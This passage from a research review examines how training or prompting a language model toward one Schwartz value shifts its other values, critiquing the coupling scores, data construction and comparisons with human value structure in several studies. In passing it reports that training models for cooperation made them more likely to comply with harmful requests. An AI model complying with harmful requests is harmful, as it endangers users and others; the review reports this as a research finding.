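More likely, Chen and Shen also divided by 10 instead of √10. With the diagonal left out, the coupling score as printed is a kind of average (the root mean square) of the ten values' own scores, so it should be about as large as they are. But a chart of the separate scores for a prompted GPT model has an axis from 0.25 to 0.55, while the coupling scores for that model are about 0.13. Dividing by 10 would explain the difference. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the chart's caption describes a different quantity, how much the ratings intensified. Other researchers can settle the matter by checking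 the code Chen and Shen released.

If Chen and Shen did divide by 10, a coupling score of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.13. Either way, the connection is weak. A correlation of 0.13 means that the order of the changes in one value accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the order of the changes in another, and a correlation of 0.04 for less than 0.2 per cent. Chen and Shen use phrases such as "globally entangled" for high scores, but none of the results they report fits those phrases.

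### Is the coupling more than chance?

Even unrelated numbers have a correlation slightly above or below zero in a small sample. Squaring makes these chance correlations positive, so they add up instead of cancelling out. With 80 samples, the typical size of a correlation between unrelated values is 1/√79, or about 0.11.

The experiment probably has close to 80 samples. To correlate ten values, each sample needs a score for all of them, and since every action belongs to one value, the natural sample is a whole test scene. With 80 samples and division by 10, ten completely independent values would have a coupling score of about 0.11 by chance. The SFT averages range from 0.101 to 0.122. If Chen and Shen instead counted expressing and opposing actions separately, there would be about 160 samples and the chance level would be about 0.08, so more of the measured coupling could be real.

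Power is the only target with published figures for every checkpoint, and its results also suggest that much of the coupling is unrelated to training. The checkpoint number is the number of training steps.

| Checkpoint | Gain, SFT | Coupling, SFT | Gain, DPO | Coupling, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.081 | 0.124 | −0.005 | 0.122 |
| 120 | 0.029 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| 160 | 0.012 | 0.121 | 0.103 | 0.141 |
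| 240 | −0.028 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| 280 | −0.013 | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.134 |
| 348 | −0.008 | 0.128 | 0.109 | 0.158 |

After 40 steps of DPO, Power had hardly moved and the coupling score was 0.122. After 120 steps, Power had moved by 0.120 in the intended direction and the score was 0.126. If the coupling score measured how much other values change because of the target, it should have been much lower at 40 steps. The last DPO checkpoint, at 0.158, is the most likely to show a real effect.

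Chen and Shen tested whether the scores are stable by recalculating them on random selections of 80 per cent of the scenes. The coupling score varied by only 0.01 or 0.02. But an average of many squared values is stable even when the values are due to chance, so this doesn't show that the score is above chance.

Another check is more convincing. The order of the ten values by their own scores stayed much the same when β changed, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.78 between settings, whereas pure noise in each trained model would have shuffled it. However, every run subtracts the same scores from before training, which can produce the same connections each time. If the original model happened to rate both Tradition and Conformity unusually high in certain scenes, both would tend to fall there in every trained version, whatever the training was about. Testing the original model several times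 and calculating the coupling between those runs would show how much of the score comes from this shared starting point.

### The comparison with human values

Chen and Shen conclude that the trade-offs "closely mirror human value organization". Their evidence is a diagram that plots each value's score on Schwartz's circle for different targets and different numbers of examples in the prompt. High-scoring values tend to be next to one another, and often include Conformity, Tradition and Security. They argue that the circle has emerged from the model's behaviour, since the calculation contains no information about the circle.

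The evidence comes from prompted models, so it doesn't show what SFT or DPO would do. Chen and Shen also don't report a measure of how well the scores match the circle or compare the match with chance. Three values picked at random from the ten would be next to one another on the circle one time in 12. That is unusual but not rare, particularly for a pattern noticed after looking at the results.

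A more basic problem is that the circle predicts which pairs of values go together and which conflict, not which values will have high scores. A value's score doesn't show which other values it correlated with, or whether the correlations were positive or negative. The diagram would look the same whether Tradition, Conformity and Security had high scores because they were strongly connected with one another or because each was connected with a value on the far side of the circle.

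Heatmaps show the sign and strength of each pair's correlation as a colour. Chen and Shen's description of these correlations fits the circle less well. They write that strong connections often link distant values and that changing a target does more than strengthen the links between neighbours. A strong negative correlation between distant values would fit the theory, while a strong positive one would count against it. Chen and Shen report both signs but don't say which pairs had which, or how many distant pairs were positive, so readers can't tell from the published text which pairs fit the theory.

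One of Chen and Shen's sample outputs goes against Schwartz's circle, which puts Power and Benevolence on opposite sides. In a scene at a crowded community health fair, the model at first offered to guide families to the services and watch their children. With instructions to care less about Power, it should have become more helpful, but it waited quietly and let the families manage on their own. This is a single example, chosen because the change was large, but it shows how easily a model can lose two opposing values together, since taking charge and helping out are often the same action.

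Even a good match in the heatmaps could simply reflect similarity between the actions. In the same scene, the actions that express Tradition and Conformity might both involve deferring to an older relative. Any change in how the model rates deference would then move both scores. Comparing pairs of actions with equally similar wording, some from neighbouring values and some from opposing ones, would show whether this similarity explains the match.

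### Other invented text about single values

No other study appears to have fine-tuned a model on invented text about one Schwartz value and published signed changes for all ten values. Several have similar material or aims.

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) uses a language model to write matched pairs of sentences, one promoting a Schwartz value and the other opposing it. The paper uses these pairs for activation steering rather than fine-tuning, but they would also make good training data because the two sentences differ in little except the value.

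In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the least resource-intensive way to shift each value, from changing the prompt to updating the weights. They focus on how well each value responds and whether the model keeps its general abilities, rather than on what happens to neighbouring values on the circle.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh dealt with the pancake problem more carefully in the scenarios they used for DPO. The scenarios cover 132 of the 171 possible pairs of the 19 refined values. Several judge models labelled every value that each side of a scenario expresses, and the researchers kept only the scenarios where each side clearly expressed its intended value. The scenarios can still express other values, but the labels at least record them.

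The most complete results on whether other traits rise or fall come from outside Schwartz's theory. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They fine-tuned three models on 50 example answers for one trait at a time and measured how much every other trait rose or fell. Before training, they also scored the example answers on the other traits and replaced questions that brought in unintended ones.

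The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the target, a figure that also includes runs with prompting and reinforcement learning. To see whether the changes resembled human psychology, Hunter and colleagues matched each trait to a concept from personality research and had Claude Opus 5.5 recall how strongly those concepts correlate in people. These correlations matched the changes after fine-tuning at 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match, and at 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest human correlations. Two of the models typically matched each other at 0.69, so the human pattern captured roughly half of what was predictable. Claude's unguided forecasts did about as well, at 0.34 to 0.35.

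A match of 0.32 is real but modest, and some of the exceptions were striking. Training for cooperation made models less agreeable, less caring toward users, and more likely to comply with harmful requests, whereas in people cooperation goes with agreeableness and concern for others.

Another result counts against any theory that places traits on a map. On Schwartz's circle, the distance between Power and Benevolence is the same in both directions, so raising either one should affect the other equally. But in the fine-tuned models, the effect of trait A on trait B barely predicted the effect of B on A, with a correlation of 0.18. Some of this asymmetry may be noise, since the researchers did each run only once. The correlation was 0.56 when they instead trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a judge scored high on the target trait. So the training method seems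 to affect whether the changes are symmetrical, and a pattern found with one method may not hold for another.

Hunter and colleagues also found that models changed in characteristic ways whichever trait they were trained on. They call this drift, and they can estimate it for any trait by averaging the effects of training on all the other traits. Chen and Shen trained on four targets, so they could roughly correct for drift in the same way, by subtracting each value's average change over the runs aimed at other values.

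## What happens after training on conversations and advice that express one value?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained 19 adapters on pairs of advice replies, one adapter for each refined Schwartz value. The adapters brought a model's advice closer to users' priorities, even without a prompt naming the values. But the tests always used two adapters at once, and the published results don't show how much each value rose or fell. Two studies of traits outside Schwartz's list provide more evidence about what happens to related traits, though neither tests the oppositions he described between values.

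### Building the advice scenarios

Each scenario is a first-person account of a conflict between two values and ends with a request for advice. In one, the narrator has won a fully funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, with no boss and a free choice of cities. But three older neighbours rely on the narrator for medication deliveries, and the narrator also feeds a sister's newborn twins in the late evening. Leaving would express Self-direction, and staying would express Benevolence.

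Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini write 1,501 scenarios, up to 12 for each of the 132 pairs of values. The two values in a pair always come from different higher-order groups. The models also wrote two short replies per scenario, one for each value, and were told to make both equally defensible. Judge models then labelled each reply with one main value and up to four secondary ones.

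To train the adapter for caring, for example, the researchers took the scenarios in which exactly one reply strongly expressed caring, and made that reply the preferred one and the other the rejected one. They used 10 of every 12 scenarios, which gave about 137 pairs per value. Adapters trained on the short replies gave advice too brief to deal with the conflict, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand both replies into full advice for the final training.

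### What the rejected replies teach

Under this rule, the rejected reply only has to lack a strong expression of the target value, but it nearly always promotes a competing value. Each of the roughly 1,250 training scenarios has two main values, which is enough for about 132 pairs per value. So most of the 137 pairs probably come from scenarios written about the target value, with rejected replies that promote a value from another group.

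That other value is often not an opposing one. If the scenarios cover the 132 combinations evenly, only about a third set a value against one from the opposite group. The rest involve neighboring groups on the circle.

In training for dominance, one of the two refined Power values, rejecting replies that argue for caring would directly cause part of the fall in caring that the circle predicts. But other rejected replies may argue for personal security, which is close enough to dominance that the circle predicts a rise. Rejecting those replies would train the model away from personal security, so a fall in that value would be weak evidence about how the model connects it to dominance.

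The preferred replies can also teach the model about neighbouring values. Advice to take charge of a project often recommends succeeding at it, which expresses Achievement. Neighbouring values tend to appear together in people's own conversations too. In *Value Faces* (2026), scores for neighbouring values had an average correlation of 0.26 across conversations, compared with −0.17 for opposing values.

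Other researchers could use the labels to estimate this influence. For each adapter, they could count how often each of the other values appears in the preferred and rejected replies, then check whether the trained model's scores follow those counts. However, the labels describe the short replies, and GPT-4o's longer versions may express other values.

### The adapters without a value prompt

For each user and scenario, the system picked two target values that were both relevant to the scenario and important to the user, and loaded their adapters together. In the residency scenario, these were Achievement and Self-direction for one user. The original Llama model advised this user to stay at home. With the two adapters and no value prompt, it recommended the residency, but still appealed to other people's welfare by adding that the skills and contacts might later help the neighbourhood.

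Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the match by ranking the values in each reply by GPT-4o-mini's ratings and comparing that ranking with the one in the user's questionnaire profile, using only the values relevant to the scenario. The average rank correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.10 to 0.25 in Qwen3-8B.

This measure can't distinguish a change in the targeted values from spillover into the others. Suppose a user ranks four relevant values in the order Achievement, Self-direction, dependability, caring, and the first two are the targets. The original reply scores 3 on the targets and 4 on the other two, so its correlation with the user's order is −0.89. The correlation becomes 0.89 if the targets rise to 5 and the others stay at 4, but also if the targets stay at 3 and the others fall to 2.

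Using two adapters at once makes their effects even harder to separate. A rise in Achievement could come from the Achievement adapter or from the Self-direction adapter. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that adapters for conflicting values may partly cancel each other out.

### Which values were hardest to shift?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values were the hardest to steer toward, probably because the models lean toward cautious and prosocial advice. They base this on the final correlations for users with different top values, but the results look different when the starting correlations are also considered. The table averages the published correlations by the group each user's top value belongs to, leaving out Hedonism, Face and Humility, which lie on the borders between groups.

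| User's top value | Llama, original | Llama, adapters | Gain | Qwen, original | Qwen, adapters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Conservation | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Users who put self-enhancement first got the least suitable advice both before and after training. The adapters helped them about as much as they helped other users. In Llama, the gain was larger for users who put dominance first (0.29) than for those who put caring first (0.24).

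Achievement is a better candidate for a value that is hard to train. Users who ranked it first had the smallest gain in Llama (0.17) and the third smallest in Qwen (0.07). This evidence is still indirect, because a user's top value was a target only when it was relevant to the scenario.

### Do neighbours rise and opposing values fall?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh write that each target value moves a reply toward compatible values and away from opposing ones. They infer this from Schwartz's circle and report no test of it. They had the ratings to test it, since GPT-4o-mini scored about 20,000 of the adapters' replies on all 19 values. The 19 rows in their charts instead show how well the advice suited users with each top value.

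They publish before-and-after ratings for untargeted values only for prompting. In the prompting study, 51 people rated the values expressed in replies from the original model and from a model prompted to favour two values. Ratings rose by 0.19 points on the six-point scale for the target values and by 0.01 for other relevant values, and did not change for irrelevant ones. These averages combine neighbouring and opposing values, so rises and falls could have cancelled out.

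Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested the assumption directly, using activation steering instead of adapters. For each of 20 values, the 19 refined ones plus objectivity, they collected questions with one value-expressing answer and one neutral answer. They steered a model toward one value at a time and measured how often it chose the value-expressing answer for each of the others. Before comparing these 380 effects with the circle, they corrected for the fact that some steering patterns affect every value and some values are easy to raise.

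The result depended on the method used to obtain the steering pattern. Patterns calculated from the difference in the model's internal signals between the two kinds of answer tended to raise compatible values relative to opposing ones. Patterns trained to make the right answers more likely moved the target about as much, but their effects on other values hardly followed the circle. One of the training objectives was similar to DPO. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities among patterns from this objective for different values correlated only 0.12 with the theory, which could be chance, while the best calculated patterns reached 0.51.

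This makes the assumption doubtful for adapters trained with DPO, at least when the data don't teach opposition. Abootorabi and colleagues used neutral rejected answers, whereas Poole and Jahanbakhsh used rejected answers that argue for a competing value. If the advice adapters do lower opposing values, those rejected answers are a likely reason. The comparison isn't exact, because an adapter can change a model in more ways than a single steering pattern can. The steering test also had only about 20 held-out questions per value, so one changed answer moved a score by about five percentage points.

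### Conversations filtered for one trait

Arora and colleagues trained models on ordinary chatbot conversations instead of invented dilemmas. They chose 15 traits, such as honesty and creativity, over Schwartz's values, which they considered hard to express in a chat and too dependent on the idea that a model has its own preferences.

A Mistral model listed the values it found in each reply. The researchers then kept the pairs where only one reply expressed the target value and marked that reply as preferred. For honesty, this gave 31,483 pairs, and they swapped the labels in 17,197 of them.

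The researchers swapped between 48 and 64 per cent of the pairs, depending on the trait. As a useful side effect, training rewarded general quality about as often as it penalized it. Without the swaps, the better replies would always have ranked first, and training on honesty would also have taught accuracy and clear writing.

This way of building training sets doesn't remove traits that tend to come with the target. If a reply appeals to both justice and fairness and the alternative appeals to neither, the pair goes into both training sets with the same preferred reply. The training sets also vary in size and accuracy. The one for empathy has 66,509 pairs, but human annotators found empathy in only 38 per cent of a sample of its preferred replies. The one for violence has 637 pairs, and the annotators found violence in 99 per cent of its sample.

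After training, the models wrote about political issues, and the same Mistral model listed the values in their texts. The table shows the three most frequent values other than the target. Base models, unlike finished ones, have not been trained as assistants.

| Target | Base models | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Fairness, equality, empathy | Fairness, accountability, equality |
| Creativity | Empathy, innovation, inclusivity | Innovation, inclusivity, empathy |
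| Honesty | Respect, transparency, accuracy | Respect, transparency, fairness |
| Deception | Accuracy, compliance, persistence | Transparency, accountability, understanding |
| Violence | Compliance, empathy, understanding | Respect, understanding, inclusivity |

Some of these links look specific to the target. Among base models, innovation is in the top five only when the target is creativity. But empathy is in the top five for 12 of the 14 other targets, so its presence after training on creativity is weak evidence of a link specific to creativity.

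The most obvious contrasts are in the last two rows, where finished models trained toward deception mostly expressed transparency and accountability. Deception wasn't among their five most frequent values, and violence wasn't in the top five for either kind of model. The training probably failed to overcome the models' earlier safety training in these cases, which is also how Arora and colleagues interpret it. The lists therefore suggest more about how the models usually write than about whether training toward deception also increases transparency.

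All the lists come from models that were trained on a trait and also prompted to express it. A model asked to write justly may mention fairness without that training, and in finished models training alone made the target trait only slightly more common. The lists therefore can't show what training contributed. Some of the overlap may also come from the Mistral model that chose the data and judged the results, since models often confuse similar values.

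The study is still relevant to neighbouring values, because fairness is close to justice in meaning and became prominent alongside it. But a list of the most frequent values doesn't show which values became rarer, so it can't test Schwartz's oppositions.

### One trait at a time, without a prompt

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, removed the prompt. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and found enough conversation data to train on 49 of them with DPO, using a separate set of 4,000 preference pairs for each value. They trained four base models this way, after first training them to follow instructions on data screened to exclude the 66 values. They repeated the experiment with SFT on machine-written replies.

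The effects were measured on 11,188 scenarios in which a model chooses between two of the 66 values. A value's score is the average rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the model's choices fit it. The effect of training is the change in that score divided by the largest change possible in the same direction. If a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 0.5, because it rose by 0.2 out of a possible 0.4. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect is −0.5. Because every scenario is a choice between two values, a gain for one tends to be a loss for another, much as with centred scores.

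Training consistently raised the target values, and its effects on other values had a clear structure and were fairly symmetrical. When Liu and colleagues averaged the effects in both directions for each pair of values, the averages correlated 0.89 with the original effects. If the two directions were unrelated, that figure would be about 0.71, so 0.89 implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A. Hunter and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 in their fine-tuned models. A map on which distance is the same in both directions is therefore more plausible for Liu and colleagues' models.

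The similarity between two values' written definitions barely predicted how training on one affected the other (correlation 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal signals when it acted on each value was a much better predictor (correlation 0.45).

Liu and colleagues sorted the 49 trained values into categories from an earlier system that draws on theories of human values, including Schwartz's. Values in the same category tended to have similar effects on the rest, and the grouping scored 1.62 standard deviations better than random ones. Groups based on the models' internal signals scored 2.61. The human-based categories capture part of the pattern, but this comparison only tests which values belong together. The constitution describes how an AI system should behave, so its list has no obvious counterpart to Power or Hedonism, and training on it can't show how training a model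 to prioritize status would affect Benevolence.

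## How does training on one value compare with prompting for it?

In models that can follow instructions, a prompt naming a value usually changes the output at least as much as fine-tuning does, and the two together change it most. Fine-tuning has a clearly larger effect only in older models and base models, which respond poorly to prompts. It is unclear which method disturbs the other values less, because no published study reports how much each of those values rose or fell under both methods. Prompted models' questionnaire answers fit Schwartz's circle fairly closely, but no published study appears to have given fine-tuned models the same test.

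### How far the target moves

The best results for training come from the oldest models. Kang and colleagues put a group's ten target scores in a prompt and had LLaMA-7B answer the PVQ. When the prompt also defined each value, the average error was 0.189, which means a typical score was off by about 2.2 points on the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6. ChatGPT's error with the same kind of prompt was 0.146 (about 1.9 points). Training LLaMA-7B with the full Value Injection Method cut the error to 0.034 (about 0.9 points). Choi and colleagues found a smaller gap with Llama-2 7B, whose error was 0.1079 with prompting (about 1.6 points) and 0.0759 with training (about 1.4 points).

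These models date from 2023, and LLaMA-7B had no training in following instructions. The task was also unusually hard to do by prompting, since the model had to reproduce ten exact scores instead of favouring one value. If Kang and colleagues' profiles are scored in reverse, as seems likely, many of the prompts described people who care more about power than about their friends. That could hurt prompting more than training, because prompting relies on what the model has already learned about such people, while training fits the model to whatever scores the profile contains.

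Arora and colleagues show how much the effect of prompting depends on earlier training. They tested eight models unchanged, with a prompt to express a trait, after DPO on that trait, and with both DPO and the prompt. The table gives the share of texts in which a judge model found the target trait, averaged over the 15 traits. Each range covers the models of that type.

| Type of model | Unchanged | Prompt | Training | Both |
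|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.4–1.9% | 1.2–1.9% | 5.4–10.5% | 18.7–27.4% |
| After SFT only | 2.8–3.0% | 25.5–33.8% | 4.1% | 30.9–38.2% |
| Finished | 2.7–2.8% | 16.2–53.8% | 3.9–4.5% | 21.5–56.4% |

In finished models, prompting produced the trait in 16 to 54 per cent of texts, while training alone produced it in about 4 per cent. When a model already had the prompt, training added only 3 to 6 percentage points.

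Base models barely responded to the prompt until they were trained. In base Llama, the prompt made almost no difference before training, but afterwards it raised the share from 8.8 to 27.4 per cent. The training data are an assistant's replies to users, so they may have taught the base models to follow instructions in general. Giving the same prompt to a base model trained on a different trait would show how much of the improvement was specific to the target.

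The comparison is somewhat biased towards prompting. The prompt told the model to express the trait explicitly, so a model could score well by praising honesty without being more honest. The training was also fairly mild. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01, which lets DPO move a model further from its starting point, raised the share of texts expressing honesty under the combined method from 25 to 59 per cent, and the share expressing creativity from 22 to 51 per cent.

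Poole and Jahanbakhsh dealt with the first problem by telling the model giving advice not to name the values, and the model rating the advice to ignore any value names. Their prompt also listed two values to favour and up to two others to give less weight. The table shows the average correlation between the values in the advice and the user's own ranking.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
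| None | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Two adapters | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Two adapters and the selected values | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The prompt and the adapters worked equally well in Llama, but in Qwen the prompt's gain was about three times the adapters' gain. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Qwen responds better to explicit instructions, which leaves less for the adapters to add. In Llama, using both together produced about 80 per cent of the sum of their separate gains, so the methods overlapped only partly.

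Users who ranked Achievement first gained the least from the prompt in both models (0.18 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen) and were among those who gained least from the adapters. The adapters' training data is therefore probably not the only cause of these small gains. The scenarios or the rating model could also be responsible.

The closer match came with somewhat weaker reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o rated the logic of Llama's advice at 4.0 without personalization, 3.8 with the prompt, 3.7 with the adapters and 3.4 with both. Human ratings fell less, from 4.1 without personalization to 3.9 with both.

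Chen and Shen come closest to comparing training with prompting on a single Schwartz value. Their prompt names and defines the value, states whether to strengthen or weaken it, and gives two, four or eight examples of someone deciding whether to take an action. The table shows the average gain across these three versions of the prompt. A positive gain is a change in the intended direction, and a gain of 0.5 equals one step on the five-point rating scale.

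| Target | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, raised | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Power, lowered | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Stimulation, lowered | 0.47 | −0.14 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Hedonism, lowered | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Prompting can also backfire. When the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to care less about Stimulation, its Stimulation score rose at all three prompt lengths, so this is unlikely to be chance. A prompt against Stimulation still has to describe exciting actions, which might encourage them, but the same kind of prompt worked on the other three models.

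### How much the other values move

Chen and Shen tested prompting, SFT and DPO with Qwen3-4B on the same scenes. The coupling score measures how closely the changes in the ten values are connected, whatever their direction.

| Target | Gain, prompt | Gain, SFT | Gain, DPO | Coupling, prompt | Coupling, SFT | Coupling, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, raised | 0.140 | −0.118 | −0.148 | 0.110 | 0.101 | 0.121 |
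| Power, lowered | 0.083 | −0.011 | 0.093 | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Stimulation, lowered | 0.527 | 0.253 | 0.081 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Hedonism, lowered | 0.417 | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.122 | 0.121 |

The prompt moved three of the four targets furthest in the intended direction and roughly matched DPO on Power. It was the only method that worked in both directions, raising Security and lowering the other three targets. In a further test, it raised Benevolence by 0.11 to 0.24 and Universalism by 0.21 to 0.34. A general fall in scores might account for most of the training results, but it can't explain these increases.

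Prompting and DPO can be compared most directly on Power, where their gains were nearly equal. The prompt with four examples raised Power by 0.09 with a coupling score of 0.11, while DPO raised it by an average of 0.093 with a score of 0.135. The higher score suggests that DPO disturbed the other values more, but when Chen and Shen recalculated the prompt's score on random selections of scenes, it varied by about 0.02, nearly as much as the difference between the methods. Most of DPO's coupling was also present before Power had changed.

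The prompting results give another reason to doubt that coupling measures spillover. Across the four models, four targets and three prompt lengths, the gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, yet coupling stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. With eight examples, Gemini's Hedonism score moved four times as far as its Security score, but coupling was 0.13 for Hedonism and 0.12 for Security. A correlation doesn't depend directly on the size of the shifts, but large real shifts should stand out more clearly from random variation. Coupling was generally highest in GPT-4o-mini, the model whose targets moved least.

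Chen and Shen don't publish the average change in each untargeted value for prompting either, so we don't know whether prompting for Power or training on it changes Universalism more when both raise Power by the same amount.

When Poole and Jahanbakhsh prompted the model for one value, human raters saw almost no average change in the other values. The raters didn't rate the values in replies from the fine-tuned adapters, because the researchers wanted to keep style differences from fine-tuning out of the comparison.

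The prompt also tells the model that some of the other values are less important. In a separate test, removing that part lowered the match with users' rankings from 0.36 to 0.30. Those instructions therefore accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the prompt's improvement over the original model. The adapters learned something similar from their rejected replies, so both methods constrain the opposing values too.

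Choi and colleagues compared the two methods' side effects outside the ten values. When Llama-2 completed sentences with toxic openings, the probability of toxic output was 17.0 per cent for the original model, 17.7 per cent with a value profile in the prompt and 30.9 per cent after training on a profile. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries left it at 17.6 per cent, so fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. The methods differed less in the share of negative statements about social groups, which rose from 7.6 per cent to 16.3 per cent with prompting and 18.5 per cent with training. The trained models also matched their target profiles more closely, so their side effects might have been smaller if they had been trained only until they matched as well as the prompted models.

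### Which method follows the circle

Rozen and colleagues added one line to the PVQ's instructions, telling the model to answer as a certain kind of person. The line described one of the 19 refined values, such as "obeying all rules and laws", and did not mention the other 18. They then mapped how the 19 scores correlated across 300 runs and compared this map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

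The researchers measured the mismatch between the maps by adding up the squared distances between corresponding values, so 0 means the maps are identical. The mismatch was 0.10 to 0.23 for the value prompts and 0.42 to 0.92 for the plain instructions. They also tried prompts that gave the model a name, a short biography, or an age, job and hobby. The value prompts fit best or tied for best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and randomness setting.

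In a second analysis, which is closer to a test of spillover, Rozen and colleagues averaged the scores by distance from the value in the prompt. Scores were high for values near it on the circle and low for distant ones, and in five of the six models the averages followed a wave like the one the cosine formula predicts. Each value counts once toward the average at every distance, so the general popularity of values such as Benevolence can't produce this pattern.

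The curve doesn't show which scores rose and which fell, because it plots them relative to the prompted value instead of the model's answers without the prompt. Suppose three values start with equal scores, and the prompt leaves a neighbouring value 1 point below the prompted value and an opposing value 3 points below it. If the prompted value rose by 2 points, the neighbour rose by 1 and the opposing value fell by 1. If the prompted value rose by 3, the neighbour rose by 2 and the opposing value didn't change.

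Yehudai and colleagues found a similar structure with the original ten values in seven models. An equal mix of answers from the ten value prompts scored between 74 and 84 out of 100 for its match with the human map. To make the mix more realistic, they used the model without a value prompt to represent the roughly 53 per cent of people who have no single dominant value, and the average score rose from 79 to 83.

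The pattern also appeared outside the questionnaire, when Yehudai and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with statements about politics, ethics and personality. Prompts for conservation and openness to change led to opposite patterns of agreement, as did prompts for self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

Prompts that only named a value produced this structure less consistently than prompts that included a description. Some of the agreement with the circle may therefore come from wording that the descriptions share. For example, the descriptions of Benevolence and Universalism both mention people's welfare.

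These results are a benchmark for trained models. Giving the 57-item PVQ to Poole and Jahanbakhsh's model, with one of its 19 adapters loaded at a time, would produce a curve directly comparable with Rozen and colleagues'.

### Why naming a value may work differently

The value prompts ask the model to answer as a person. Language models learn from text about people, in which someone who obeys every rule may also be polite to older relatives and wary of dares. A prompt that mentions only the rules can therefore lead the model to answer the other questions as that kind of person would. Rozen and colleagues similarly suggest that models treat the named value as a context for all their answers.

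Fine-tuning on text makes the example answers more probable, which a model can achieve without imitating a person. If the examples are meant to lower Conformity, the model might learn to give a 1 to any statement that mentions rules, or to write more bluntly. Neither change implies a change in Stimulation, although a person who stopped caring about rules might well become more adventurous.

Rozen and colleagues note that studies of newspapers and social media have found values in the text, but not necessarily the relations between them that Schwartz's theory predicts. An article can present both sides of a dilemma, while a person tends to settle on one over time. A model could therefore learn accurately from texts about one value without learning how someone who holds that value would answer questions about the others.

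An experiment by Yehudai and colleagues offers some support for this explanation. They showed models a completed PVQ, with answers typical of someone who holds a particular value, instead of a description of that value. They tested whether the models' values and behaviour, such as giving to charity, were related in the way they are in people. The average correlation with the human pattern was 0.42, compared with 0.59 when the prompt described the value. Most models matched the human pattern less closely with the completed questionnaire than with a short description, even though the questionnaire contained information about all ten values.

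But the models differed widely. The correlation with the completed questionnaire was only 0.17 in Qwen3-235B but 0.68 in GPT-OSS-120B, slightly higher than with the description. Some models can apparently infer a type of person from a set of answers. The experiment didn't involve fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether they would do the same when learning from examples.

The Value Injection Method trains a model to name a value before giving a rating, which could evoke the same type of person as a prompt that names the value. If naming the value has this effect, a model trained on such answers about Tradition should follow Schwartz's circle more closely than one trained on the ratings alone, provided that the data don't cover the other nine values.

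## Why would training on one value move the others?

Training on one value could move the others for three reasons. The training texts may express other values too, the model may represent related values in overlapping ways, and its earlier training may determine which answers change easily. All three could be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the other values move because the texts also express them, training on texts that express only the target value should not change the other nine. If they move because the model's representations overlap, they should change even with such texts, and measurements of the overlap before training should predict those changes. If earlier training matters, the same texts should affect a base model and a post-trained model differently.

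### Texts that express several values

Arguments rarely appeal to a single value. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report that 94 per cent of the arguments in the Touché23-ValueEval collection have at least two of the 54 specific values. The published frequencies add up to about four specific values per argument. 89 per cent of the arguments also have more than one of the 20 broader categories, so at most about 1,000 of the 9,324 have only one. Somewhat more have only one of Schwartz's ten values, which merge categories such as caring and dependability.

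The labelling instructions may have contributed to this overlap. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), annotators were told to select one to five values per argument, which may have encouraged them to look for a second value.

Arguments often combine values that are far apart on Schwartz's circle. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues print six sample arguments that appeal to justice, which belongs to Universalism. Three also have a Security label and one has a Power label, while only one has a label from neighbouring Benevolence. One of the six defends economic sanctions on the grounds that they provide security and ensure fair treatment. Six hand-picked examples can't show how common each combination is, but the frequencies of the individual values suggest why distant values often appear together. "Be just" applies to 24 per cent of the arguments and "have a stable society" to 18.9 per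 cent, so about 420 arguments would have both by chance. "Have pleasure" and "have an exciting life", from the neighbouring values Hedonism and Stimulation, would appear together by chance in only about five.

Mixed texts should therefore cause more spillover in one direction than the other. Suppose 60 arguments appeal to both pleasure and a stable society, and these make up about a fifth of the arguments about pleasure but only 3 per cent of those about a stable society. Training on Hedonism would then teach a model a fair amount of Security, but it would learn almost no Hedonism from training on Security. The circle predicts no such difference. Hunter and colleagues found lopsided effects in fine-tuned models, though they studied other traits and noise may explain part of the result.

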